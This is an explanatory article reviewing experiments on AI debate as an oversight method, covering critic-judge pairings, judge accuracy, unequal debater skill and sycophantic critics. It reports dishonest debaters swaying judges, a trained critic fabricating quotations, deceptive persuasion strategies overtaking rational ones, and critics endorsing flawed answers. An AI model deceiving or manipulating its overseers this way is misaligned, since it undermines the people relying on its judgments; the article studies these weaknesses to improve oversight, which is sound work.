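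Using larger models doesn't automatically give the critic an advantage. Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models were better critics, but that their own answers were also harder to criticise. If the proposer and the critic are copies of the same model, an improvement to the model helps both.

### Five pairings of debater and judge

Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a judge who can see everything, using two kinds of task that a computer can mark. They used 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. A puzzle answer counted as right only if every cell matched.

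The proposer and the critic were copies of one model, and the judge was a weaker model from the same family. The critic examined the proposer's answer, committed to agreeing or disagreeing with it, and argued for that position over two rounds. The judge then decided whether the answer was correct. The main comparison was with open consultancy, which has no critic.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judge by *macro-F1*, which treats sound and flawed answers as two categories and averages the judge's performance on them. For flawed answers, the F1 score is

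2*R* / (2*R* + *S* + *M*),

where *R* is the number of flawed answers the judge rejects, *S* is the number of sound answers it rejects by mistake, and *M* is the number of flawed answers it misses. The score for sound answers works the same way with the roles reversed.

Suppose 70 out of 100 answers are sound. A judge who accepts all 100 is 70% accurate, but has an F1 of 0.82 for sound answers and 0 for flawed ones, so the macro-F1 is only 0.41. A judge who accepts 60 of the sound answers and rejects 20 of the 30 flawed ones is 80% accurate and has a macro-F1 of 0.76. Macro-F1 heavily penalises accepting everything, which matters here because consultancy tends to make judges agree with the proposer.

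| Debater | Judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Debate's gain over consultancy, in macro-F1 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% | 13% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% | 29% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |

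Debate clearly helped on three pairings and had no detectable effect on the other two. The puzzle results are imprecise, with 95% intervals of about 6 to 23 points for Gemini and 6 to 26 for Opus. The two null results rule out only gains larger than about 3 to 5 points.

The 14-point gain for the larger Qwen pairing also depended on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own checks, which sometimes led it to report bugs that didn't exist. In one debate, the proposer and critic correctly agreed that a program worked, but the judge rejected it for a fault that the previous line of code already prevented. With a simpler prompt, consultancy's score rose, debate's barely changed, and the gain fell to 7.3 points.

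Debate's advantage came from more than giving the judge extra text to read. In a preliminary test on the two Qwen pairings, Elasky and colleagues replaced the critic with a second consultant, who wrote and defended an answer of its own. This made no clear difference on the larger pairing and lowered the score on the smaller one. Double consultancy did better in the earlier self-play study, but the consultants there argued for opposite answers, whereas neither consultant in this test argued against anything.

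### Which mistakes the critic prevented

Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer flawed answers. The table shows the share of each judge's verdicts in which it accepted a flawed answer, and includes a condition in which the judge saw the answer without any arguments.

| Debater and judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 17.0% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
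| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 13.3% | 18.3% | 8.3% |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 16.0% | 27.7% | 18.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 13.0% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 11.3% | 13.3% | 14.9% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, it cut wrong acceptances by 7.3 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy, without increasing wrong rejections. Elasky and colleagues consider wrong acceptance the worse error for training because it rewards flawed work, while wrong rejection only withholds a reward from good work.

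These figures look small because most answers were sound. Opus 4.5 accepted about 70% of the flawed answers in consultancy and 47% in debate. That is a large improvement, but a judge that still accepts nearly half of flawed answers is not safe to rely on.

The Opus row also shows that the benefit of debate depends on the baseline. The judge accepted fewer flawed answers when it read the answer alone than when it read the debate. One-sided advocacy had made it too trusting, and the critic mostly corrected this. But the judge alone also wrongly rejected 21% of all the answers, and debate reduced that to 0.8%.

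### The critic has to be a better classifier than the judge

Each critic agrees or disagrees with the answer, and this verdict can be scored in the same way as the judge's. In the three successful pairings, the critic had a higher macro-F1 than the judge had with the answer alone. Once the judge also saw the critic's opening statement, its score came within three points of the critic's. In the other two pairings, the critic had little or no advantage over the judge.

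Detection and false-alarm rates can be calculated from the counts that Elasky and colleagues give. The judge's rates are the shares of flawed and sound answers, respectively, that it rejected when it saw no arguments.

| Debater and judge | Critic's detection rate | Critic's false-alarm rate | Flawed answers rejected by judge alone | Sound answers rejected by judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 73% | 5% | 36% | 6% |
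| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 78% | 1% | 65% | 17% |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 49% | 3% | 60% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 47% | 4% | 60% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 63% | 16% | 68% | 21% |

How good a critic needs to be depends on the judge. The Opus and gpt-oss critics caught flaws and raised false alarms at almost the same rates, but only the Opus critic was useful. The gpt-oss judge already caught more flaws than its critic, with about as few false alarms, so the critic didn't help. The Opus judge also caught more flaws than its critic, but it rejected a third of the sound answers, and its critic could help it identify which of those to accept.

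A more familiar measure, the gap between how well a model checks answers and how well it produces them, did not predict where debate would help. Models are often better at checking, and this was true of every debater in the study. The debaters solved 60 to 74% of the problems alone but classified 76 to 91% of answers correctly. This gap compares the critic's checking with its own solving, so it doesn't show whether the critic is better than the judge.

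Elasky and colleagues also tried closing the gap between critic and judge by replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the critic. They left the debates unchanged. Consultancy's macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while debate's stayed at about 0.84. The new judge could do most of the critic's work itself, so debate's advantage shrank from 14 points to 3.3. With the simpler prompt, it shrank to 1.9 points, which was no longer statistically significant.

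### The judge has to check what the critic claims

A good objection helps only if the judge looks into it. One programming problem asked for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The proposer's program rejected a request only if *s* was less than *n* or above a maximum. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, so the program accepted some impossible requests. Without a critic, the judge ran the examples supplied with the problem, found that they worked, and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge derived it again, tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, saw that the total must be at least 5, and rejected the program.

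In another case, the gpt-oss critic correctly objected that a program failed when *n* = 0, printing 4 instead of 1. The judge included this case in a table of checks but mistakenly treated the code as having a special rule for zero. It dismissed the objection with 99% confidence.

To see how common each pattern was, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of the transcripts and record whether the judge had checked anything itself. Among correct verdicts, the judges in the three successful pairings checked 78 to 100% of the time in every format. The gpt-oss judge checked 67 to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16 to 31% of the time with one. Qwen3-4B checked 61 to 67% of the time without a critic and 25 to 53% with one. These two judges often summarised the critic's position as if it were testimony. No person checked Claude's labels, so the size of the drop is more informative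 than the exact percentages.

The five pairings cannot separate the two conditions, because in each one either the critic was better than the judge and the judge checked its claims, or neither was true. The researchers did not test a strong critic with a judge that never checks, so it is unclear how much of debate's benefit depends on checking.

The judge may check the critic's claims less than the transcripts suggest. In a later analysis of the code debates, the judge in the larger Qwen pairing had a recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it classifies correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is expected, because the questions that mislead the critic are probably harder. But the researchers concluded that much of the time the judge was probably accepting the critic's claims without checking them, despite instructions to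 check. If so, debate improves the verdict only when the critic is honest and accurate.

### Mathematics and the capability floor

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, wrote that they had at first left out mathematics because the models in trial debates often reached the right final answer through nonsensical steps, even on olympiad problems only a few months old. A critic who exposed a bad step would be attacking a correct answer, so marking only the final answer was a poor test of criticism.

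They added mathematics in June 2026, when they rewrote their summary of the work. The mathematics tests used three sets of competition problems, still marked by their final answers, and the same three model pairings as the code tests. Debate now beat consultancy on five of eight combinations of models and task. The gpt-oss pairing, where debate had not helped with code, gained 6.4 points in mathematics, and the larger Qwen pairing gained 15.5.

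The mathematics results are much weaker when the baseline is a judge who saw only the answer. The larger Qwen pairing gained 4.9 points over this baseline, gpt-oss lost 0.4 and the smaller Qwen pairing lost 5. Consultancy was worse than no argument at all for all three, so again, much of debate's apparent benefit came from protecting the judge from one-sided advocacy.

The capability floor is the level of ability below which a judge cannot make use of debate. The share of problems a judge can solve does not by itself determine whether it is above the floor. Gemini 3 Flash solved 13% of its puzzles and benefited from debate, while Qwen3-4B solved 52% of its programming problems and did not. The floor also varies with the task, since the same gpt-oss judge was apparently below it in code and above it in mathematics. It is better understood as the point at which a judge starts checking claims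 in a particular domain, and finding it requires testing.

### Two objections from readers

One reader objected that macro-F1 could reward a judge just for accepting fewer answers. Suppose half the answers are sound, and two judges guess at random. One accepts half the answers and the other accepts 90%. Both are right half the time, but the first has a macro-F1 of 0.5 and the second about 0.4. If debate only made judges accept fewer answers, it could raise their scores without making them better at telling sound answers from flawed ones.

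In reply, the researchers calculated how much of the gain a shift in acceptance rates could produce. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge accepted 79% of answers in debate and 86.4% in consultancy. Random judges with those acceptance rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about one point, whereas the measured gain was 14 points. The researchers also reported balanced accuracy, which averages the share of sound answers accepted and the share of flawed answers rejected, and is 50% for any judge who guesses. Balanced accuracy rose by 13 to 14 points in all three successful pairings, while ordinary accuracy rose by 7.6 points for Qwen and about 11 for Gemini and Opus. The gain is therefore real, but smaller in ordinary accuracy than the headline figures suggest.

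The same reader said the critic was not really an adversary. It decided privately whether the answer was right, and both debaters could see its reasons afterwards, so the setup looked more like an elaborate grading system than a debate. The researchers agreed that it was not adversarial. They had wanted a fair comparison with open consultancy, where nobody has to defend a position they think is false, and they planned to train models under both adversarial and cooperative rewards. In their cooperative scheme, the debaters gain or lose when they disagree, get nothing when they agree on a right answer, and are both penalised when they agree on a wrong one.

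This objection limits what the experiment can show about safety. The prompts told the critic that it would lose if it opposed a sound answer, and nobody trained it to win. Its false-alarm rate was at most 5% on four of the five pairings, but the rate might be much higher in a critic rewarded for every rejection.

### An audit before use

Elasky and colleagues propose a test for anyone who wants to use debate to label answers:

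1. Take a small sample of the real task for which the correct labels are known.
2. Have the judge classify each answer without any arguments.
3. Have the critic classify the same answers, and compare its macro-F1 with the judge's.
4. Run short debates and read the transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims or only repeats them.

They advise using debate only where the critic has a clear advantage. If it doesn't, or if the judge won't check, they expect further rounds of argument to help little.

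The sample cannot be very small. With 120 puzzles, debate's gain was uncertain by about 8 to 10 points in either direction, while 976 programming problems were enough to detect gains of 3 to 5 points. An audit of a hundred answers could therefore detect only a large advantage. Someone also has to supply correct labels, which is hardest for the research plans and long agent tasks where oversight is most needed.

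Mistakes in those labels can be worse than having too few of them. In earlier debates on BigCodeBench, a popular set of Python tasks, judges appeared to accept 90% of flawed answers after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw the answer alone. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faulty tests and unclear instructions, and an automated review flagged problems in 57% of the tasks. One task specified a series of dates that included both the first and last day, but its test required a series one day shorter, so judges who accepted correct programs were marked wrong.

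### Judges who already have a view

In the study by Carro and colleagues, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about topics such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, but many of them had started with a mistaken belief.

The five commercial LLM judges were already 85 to 93% accurate before they read a debate, probably because the relevant facts were in their training data. Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Three small open models, which started less accurate, all got worse, and Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks. Debate could add little information for the commercial models, and the small models may have been unable to evaluate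 the arguments.

They also gave LLM judges a true or false general belief about each topic in their instructions, to imitate people who start with an opinion. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further toward the belief it was given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one. Consultancy had the opposite effect in both cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, and its accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The judges had been told both to answer from their assigned point of view and to change their minds if the arguments were good enough, so the results may partly reflect how each model balanced those instructions.

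Human judges could tell to some extent when they were right. Among those who had read a debate, 61.3% chose the correct statement, compared with 75% of the 27.6% who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. An overseer could use the confident verdicts and send the rest for further review.

### Panels of judges

Several judges might do better than one when a single judge cannot use the critic's argument. Carro and colleagues tested this by combining the verdicts of people who had read the same kind of debate. Weighting each person's vote by their confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result in the study, and a simple majority vote reached 62.5%. Letting people discuss the debate before their final answer did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

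Panels of LLMs gained much less. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference under any of the rules. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. Copies of one model tend to make the same errors, so an extra vote adds little information.

Discussion also favoured the majority over the correct answer. In three-judge panels of identical models, judges who held a correct minority view gave it up 25.8% of the time, while judges with a mistaken minority view corrected it 17.7% of the time. This is a problem for debate, which relies on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood. The pattern reversed in mixed panels, where discussion among seven judges drawn from several models raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges also had different demographic personas, so it is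 unclear whether the variety of models or of personas helped.

### When a few fact-checks make the judge worse

Judges often fail to check what debaters claim, but a small experiment in April 2026 suggests that giving them a way to check can backfire. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote descriptions of three fictional continents, along with 106 questions that each required several facts to answer. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which could read the description, argued for opposite answers. The judge could not read it, but could ask another model a limited number of times whether the text supported a particular claim. That model could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

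| Checks allowed | Dishonest debater's win rate, 70B judge | Dishonest debater's win rate, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | (not run) |

For both judges, the dishonest debater won more often when the judge had one, two or five checks than when it had none. With twenty checks, the larger judge made no mistakes, but that setting had only 39 debates, while the others had 318 each.

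The transcripts point to two causes. In about 60% of the cases where checking misled the larger judge, the judge asked about a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater and was told "no". In one of these, it asked whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text confirmed the payment but did not mention a dispute, so the correct reply was "not addressed". In about 80% of the cases where checking misled the smaller judge, the judge checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and then gave that debater credit for being right.

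The first problem is partly a fault in the fact-checker and might disappear with a better one. The second comes from the judge's choice of what to check. A debater facing a few checks can fill its speeches with true statements that don't support its conclusion. A critic can prevent this only by directing the judge to the claim the answer depends on.

The debaters in this experiment may also have been too weak to test the method properly. The larger judge was right 98% of the time with no checks and no knowledge of the fictional world, so the false arguments must have been easy to spot from the debate alone. A more persuasive dishonest debater would have won more often when the judge had no checks, and the experiment cannot show whether a few checks would then help the judge or mislead it further.

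## Debaters of unequal persuasive skill

A judge may side with a debater because it is right or because it argues better. When a model debates a copy of itself, both sides have the same skill, so the verdict depends mainly on how much easier the truth is to defend. Most experiments use this setup. In practice, the critic may argue much better or much worse than the proposer, and the verdict can then depend more on skill than on truth.

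The same thing can happen when a panel of LLM evaluators discusses a verdict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests that discussion made one such panel less reliable because an accurate evaluator may be unpersuasive, while a persuasive one may win the others over to its biased initial judgment. The paper supports this explanation with example cases but doesn't measure how often it happens.

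### Measuring persuasive skill

A raw win rate can mislead because some answers are easier to defend than others. Suppose a debater wins 70% of its debates when it argues for the correct answer and 40% when it argues for the incorrect answer to the same questions. Its average win rate is 55%, so it is slightly more persuasive than its opponent. If it had argued only for correct answers, its 70% win rate would have exaggerated that advantage. This is why Khan and colleagues had debaters swap sides and averaged the results.

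The opponent also has to be a different debater, because a model facing its own copy wins half its debates however good it is. Khan and colleagues compared 20 debaters, which they built from four LLMs by varying how many drafts each model wrote and whether it revised them after criticism. Playing every pairing would have taken 190 matches, so they ran a 40-match Swiss-style tournament, which pairs debaters with similar records and avoids rematches.

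They then searched for the Elo ratings that best predicted the observed win rates. A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%, and 200 points means 76%. Only differences between ratings matter, so the researchers set the rating of an unmodified Claude 2.1 to zero.

An answer key makes it possible to give each debater two ratings, one for debates in which it has the correct answer and one for debates in which it has the wrong one. If *C* is the first debater's rating when correct and *W* is its opponent's rating when wrong, the judge should choose the correct answer with probability

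1 / (1 + 10^((*W* − *C*)/400)).

When a model debates its own copy, *C* − *W* is the value of being right, measured in Elo points.

All these ratings depend on the judge. GPT-4-Turbo, the main judge in the tournament, favoured longer arguments, so Khan and colleagues imposed strict word limits. LLM judges sometimes changed their verdicts when the two answers swapped places, so each judge read every debate in both orders. Human judges seem to respond to different things than LLM judges do. The debater in the main human experiment had a rating of 141 from LLM judges, and the researchers later tried two weaker ones, rated 79 and −60. Both persuaded people less than the first, as expected, but their results were very similar despite the 139-point gap between them.

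### When both sides improve together

Khan and colleagues next had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions about stories the judge could not read. The higher a debater's tournament rating, the more accurate the judge tended to be. More persuasive debaters were better at defending either answer, but their advantage over weaker debaters was larger when they defended the correct one.

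The judge's access to checked quotations helps explain this. Software compared every quotation with the story and marked it as verified or unverified. Stronger debaters used longer, genuine quotations, while weaker ones more often invented quotations. When the researchers removed quotations and left only arguments, the judge's accuracy fell, because a debater with the wrong answer could make up its own version of the story. The result may not carry over to subjects where evidence is harder to check.

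In consultancy, by contrast, judges became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive. Consultancy can also mislead human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1% among human judges with mainstream beliefs, while consultancy lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9%.

The tournament selected persuasive speeches but did not train the debaters. Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a debater in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They first trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to imitate earlier debates by people and by GPT-4. The model then wrote two versions of a speech and continued the debate from each. Each version's score came from the judge's confidence at the end of the debate, and training moved the model toward the version that scored better.

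During training, the model's expected win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, even though the debaters were not rewarded for making the judge accurate. The number of quoted words in their speeches rose by 96%. GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training, ranked the debaters almost exactly as the original judge did, with a correlation of 0.98. For models trained as consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the quirks of the original judge.

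The improvement provides little evidence about the value of a critic. Judges were nearly as accurate in double consultancy (75%) as in debate (77%), and they were as accurate after one-turn debates, which left no room for rebuttal, as after two-turn debates. Training had taught the models to present better evidence, but it had not clearly taught them to expose flaws.

In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) changed the debaters' instructions but not the models. They started with 35 sets of instructions in seven styles, such as rational argument, appeals to authority and appeals to emotion. They discarded the less persuasive half within each style, had an LLM write variations on the rest, and repeated this for 20 generations. In a run with only ten questions, Elo ratings and judge accuracy correlated at 0.89. In a run with 100 questions,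 rational strategies led for most of the experiment, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations.

All three studies measured judge accuracy in debates between equally skilled debaters, so whenever the liar improved, its honest opponent did too. They show that a general increase in persuasive skill need not make judges less accurate, at least when debaters can quote a text that the judge can't see, but they didn't test what happens when only the liar improves. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, an audience member asked whether rewarding debaters for winning would teach them to manipulate people. The speaker replied that the main protection is the other debater, who has to point the manipulation out. A less skilled debater would be less able to do this.

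### The debater that gives up

High judge accuracy can also come from a debater that doesn't try. Khan and colleagues warn about a model that concedes whenever it has to defend the wrong answer. When two copies of this model debate, measured accuracy is 100% because the copy with the wrong answer always gives up, even though the protocol is useless.

A concession shows only which answer the model already believes is wrong. If the model is mistaken, it will concede when defending the right answer, and if it can't tell which answer is right, the judge learns nothing. A model trying to deceive the judge would have no reason to concede. The perfect score is therefore not evidence that debate works in these cases, where it is most needed.

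In debates between different models, a debater that always concedes on the wrong side automatically loses half its debates once the sides are swapped, so its average win rate can't exceed 50%. Khan and colleagues therefore advise researchers to optimize debaters for Elo rating rather than judge accuracy. They also recommend giving both sides the same instructions, because telling a model that its answer is wrong makes it more likely to concede. They preferred questions about stories partly because a long text usually contains something that supports a wrong answer, whereas their models often conceded on general-knowledge tests.

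A milder version of this problem may affect many debate experiments. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports the effect, though its design could not measure judge accuracy. If models argue less well for claims they disbelieve, part of the apparent advantage of truth comes from their reluctance to lie. Training a debater to win from either side could remove that reluctance. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that earlier training had inclined their models toward honesty, and that debate may not work as well with deceptive models.

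### When one debater is stronger

Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023) reports the most direct test of unequal debaters. Anthropic trained versions of Claude 2 to argue for opposite answers to questions about a hidden text. The debaters' skill had no strong effect on the judge's accuracy when their ratings were equal, but accuracy was "quite seriously impacted" when the ratings differed. Training the judge on questions with known answers made it noticeably less sensitive to this gap and raised its accuracy with equally rated debaters from 73.1% to 77.7%. The debaters wrote their arguments without seeing each other's, so a weaker honest debater could not answer a misleading claim. The models are also old, and the size of the effect may be different today.

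Evenly matched debaters can still perform unequally on a particular question. Khan and colleagues read every debate in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. In 67% of them, the debater arguing for the right answer chose poor quotations, and in 26% it did not respond properly to its opponent. The judge's own inattention contributed to 25% of the errors. An error could have more than one cause.

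The Elo formula can illustrate how much a mismatch in skill could matter, though the numbers here are hypothetical and don't come from an experiment. Suppose that arguing for the correct answer gives a debater a 150-point Elo advantage, whatever the debaters' skill. The honest side then wins 70% of debates against an equally skilled opponent. If its opponent is 200 points stronger, the honest side is effectively 50 points behind and wins 43%. If the honest side is 200 points stronger, it is effectively 350 points ahead and wins 88%.

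| Skill gap | Honest side wins if stronger | Honest side wins if weaker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 100 | 81% | 57% | 69% |
| 200 | 88% | 43% | 66% |
| 400 | 96% | 19% | 58% |

The last column shows the judge's accuracy when the correct answer is assigned to one of the debaters at random. With a 200-point gap, accuracy falls only from 70% to about 66%, because the stronger debater's honest wins offset most of its dishonest ones. But when the stronger debater argues for the wrong answer, accuracy is 43%, which is worse than a coin toss. That figure is more relevant than the average if the stronger debater is usually the dishonest one.

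In the tournament by Khan and colleagues, the best-of-16 version of GPT-4-Turbo was rated about 200 Elo points above that of GPT-3.5. When two equal GPT-4-Turbo debaters faced each other, the judge chose the correct answer 76% of the time, which implies that arguing for the correct answer also gave a debater an advantage of about 200 points. By this rough calculation, an honest GPT-3.5 would have had about an even chance of beating a dishonest GPT-4-Turbo.

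When a proposer debates a critic, the kind of error the judge makes depends on which of them is more persuasive. In the next table, the advantage is still 150 points, and 70% of the proposer's answers are assumed to be sound.

| Critic compared with proposer | Flawed answers rejected | Sound answers accepted | Judge accuracy | Flawed share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 points weaker | 43% | 88% | 75% | 22% |
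| Equal | 70% | 70% | 70% | 15% |
| 200 points stronger | 88% | 43% | 56% | 11% |

The judge is most accurate with the weaker critic because most answers are sound and that critic rarely overturns them. The weaker critic also lets through the largest number of flawed answers. The stronger critic makes accepted answers safer but leads the judge to reject more than half of the sound answers. An overseer who looked only at judge accuracy would choose the weaker critic, which might be the wrong choice if a flawed answer could do serious harm.

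The illustration assumes that the stronger critic is not especially good at deception. A critic trained against a fixed judge may become so, as one did in a 2026 training study by Kenton and colleagues. That critic routinely made up quotations from the proposer and easily swayed the judge.

### How far skill can move a verdict

Courts face the same problem, since a judge should listen to both parties without simply favouring the better lawyer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested whether LLM judges can do this. The study used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one of the original judges had dissented, so competent lawyers could defend either result. Four models wrote arguments for both parties, and 20 judge set-ups decided between them. The study assigned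 advocates to parties at random, so an advocate that won far more than half its cases must have done so because of its arguments.

The stronger advocate had an advantage with every judge, winning an average of 58% to 71% of cases across all pairs of advocates, depending on the judge. This equals a lead of roughly 55 to 155 Elo points. In each judge's most lopsided pairing, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of cases. The widest gap was usually between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-chat was the most easily swayed judge.

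The averages are slightly inflated. For each pair, Suttle and Lillis count whichever advocate won more often as the stronger, so random variation always adds to the apparent effect. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge who decided by coin toss would appear to favour the "stronger" advocate about 54% of the time. The effects they found are still statistically significant for every judge.

These cases have no agreed right answer, so the study can measure how far advocates sway a judge but not whether they make it less accurate. Some of that influence may be legitimate, because a better advocate may raise a point that the judge would have missed. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against itself, with one side given a summary of the arguments from the real case. The side with the summary won more often in all eight tests, though usually by a small margin. Legal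 content therefore matters, but presentation probably does too. Two law graduates who compared the arguments both rated GPT-5.1 highest, but neither ranked GPT-4o last, whereas the LLM judges consistently did.

A judge can resist skilled advocates and still be a poor judge. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was among the hardest judges for a skilled advocate to sway, apparently because it could not tell which argument was stronger. It changed its verdict in 58% of trials when the researchers reversed the order of the parties, and 82% of the time after reading a one-sided argument for the opposite result. Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed to judge much more independently, changing its verdict in only 11% of the reversed trials and 7 to 11% of the time after a one-sided argument.

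An overseer also cannot assume that judges will notice when a debater is manipulating them. When debaters were evenly matched, judges' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy. When Khan and colleagues discarded human verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and the remaining verdicts were 94% accurate. In the detective-story debates by Liu and colleagues, where one side's speeches usually exploited weaknesses in human judgment, the most confident judges were right less than half of the time. Judges who reported more experience with debates or mysteries were no less susceptible to manipulation. The tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, but a confidence threshold that works when debaters are evenly matched may fail when one of them is manipulative.

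### When both debaters outmatch the judge

The debaters may also be equal to each other but much more capable than the judge. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how the success of oversight depends on this gap. They estimated each model's general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They also gave each model separate Elo ratings for judging and for debating.

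More capable models were better judges on three of the four sets of questions. But as debaters, they were no better at defeating the judge. Engels and colleagues find this promising for oversight, because improving the judge helps while improving the debaters doesn't seem to hurt. They had expected the debaters' ratings to stay flat, since a more capable model argues for the truth as well as against it. The flat ratings are therefore not evidence that debate would work when a strong liar faces a weak critic.

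The researchers used these ratings to model nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. The chain succeeds only if every step does. Success becomes less likely as the gap between the first overseer and the final model grows. At a gap of 400 points, the success rate for debate is 51.7%, barely more than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. The other three games had success rates between 9.4% and 13.5%, but this comparison makes debate look better than it is, because guessing almost never wins those games, one of which is finding hidden sabotage in computer code.

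That figure is also an extrapolation. The models in the experiment spanned only 274 points of general ability, so none of the debates had a 400-point gap. The researchers used 20 questions from each set, and they told the debaters to persuade the judge but did not train them to. The estimate is stronger evidence that the benefit of debate can shrink as the gap widens than it is of the point at which the benefit disappears.

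Giving the debaters another turn may partly make up for a weak judge. In the 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. Letting the proposer reply to the critic then raised proposer accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply. By contrast, Khan and colleagues had found that when GPT-3.5 judged longer debates, its accuracy fell after the second round. They suspected that the honest debater was choosing poor quotations. If so, an extra turn helps only a debater skilled enough to use it.

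## Critics that agree too readily

A persuasive critic does not help if it agrees with a flawed answer. Its detection rate depends on how often it notices a flaw and how often it objects to a flaw it has noticed. A critic that notices 90% of flaws but objects to only half of those has a detection rate of 45%. A less able critic that notices 45% and always objects has the same rate. More ability would do little for the first critic, because it lacks a reason to object to many of the flaws it already notices.

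Critics that are free to agree tend to agree too often. In the 2026 experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the Opus critic endorsed roughly ten flawed answers for every sound one it attacked. This ratio can't show whether the critic missed the flaws or noticed them but did not report them.

An able critic might withhold objections for several reasons. Developers train chatbots partly on human approval, which can reward sycophancy, the habit of agreeing too readily. A critic may also defer to a majority or to a proposer that sounds confident. It may have been prompted to comment constructively, or trained without a reward for objecting.

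A critic can be polite and still tell the judge exactly what to check, as in "I may be missing something, but this program fails when *n* = 0." The harm comes from a critic that praises the program and omits the failure. Many experiments on agreeable models change tone and willingness to object together, which makes it hard to tell which one affected the results.

### Peacemakers and troublemakers

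*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy in debate as excessive agreement in which a model puts harmony ahead of its role in the debate. A sycophantic debater gives up a right answer to match someone else's wrong one, while a sycophantic judge repeats a polished argument without checking it.

Groups of two or three models, drawn from Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, discussed multiple-choice questions for five rounds. Some groups settled the answer among themselves, as in the "multi-agent debate" that ends in a vote. In others, a judge chose between the debaters' answers.

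Their main measure is the *disagreement collapse rate*. It covers only questions on which the debaters start out divided and at least one of them is right. Without a judge, the rate is

(questions that end in a shared wrong answer + questions that end still divided) / (all such questions).

With a judge, the measure is the share of these questions on which the judge picks a wrong answer. The name is a little misleading, because a debate also counts as a collapse when one debater defends the truth to the end against a stubborn opponent, which is what a critic should do when there is a judge.

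| Two debaters | CommonsenseQA, no judge | CommonsenseQA, judge | MMLU-Pro, no judge | MMLU-Pro, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Qwen | 82% | 41% | 63% | 46% |
| Llama and Llama | 86% | 41% | 62% | 37% |
| Qwen and Llama | 80% | 36% | 55% | 42% |

These judges did only modestly better than random guessing between one right and one wrong answer, which would fail half of the time. Without a judge, pairs of debaters scored 81 to 84% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, while a single model scored about 85%.

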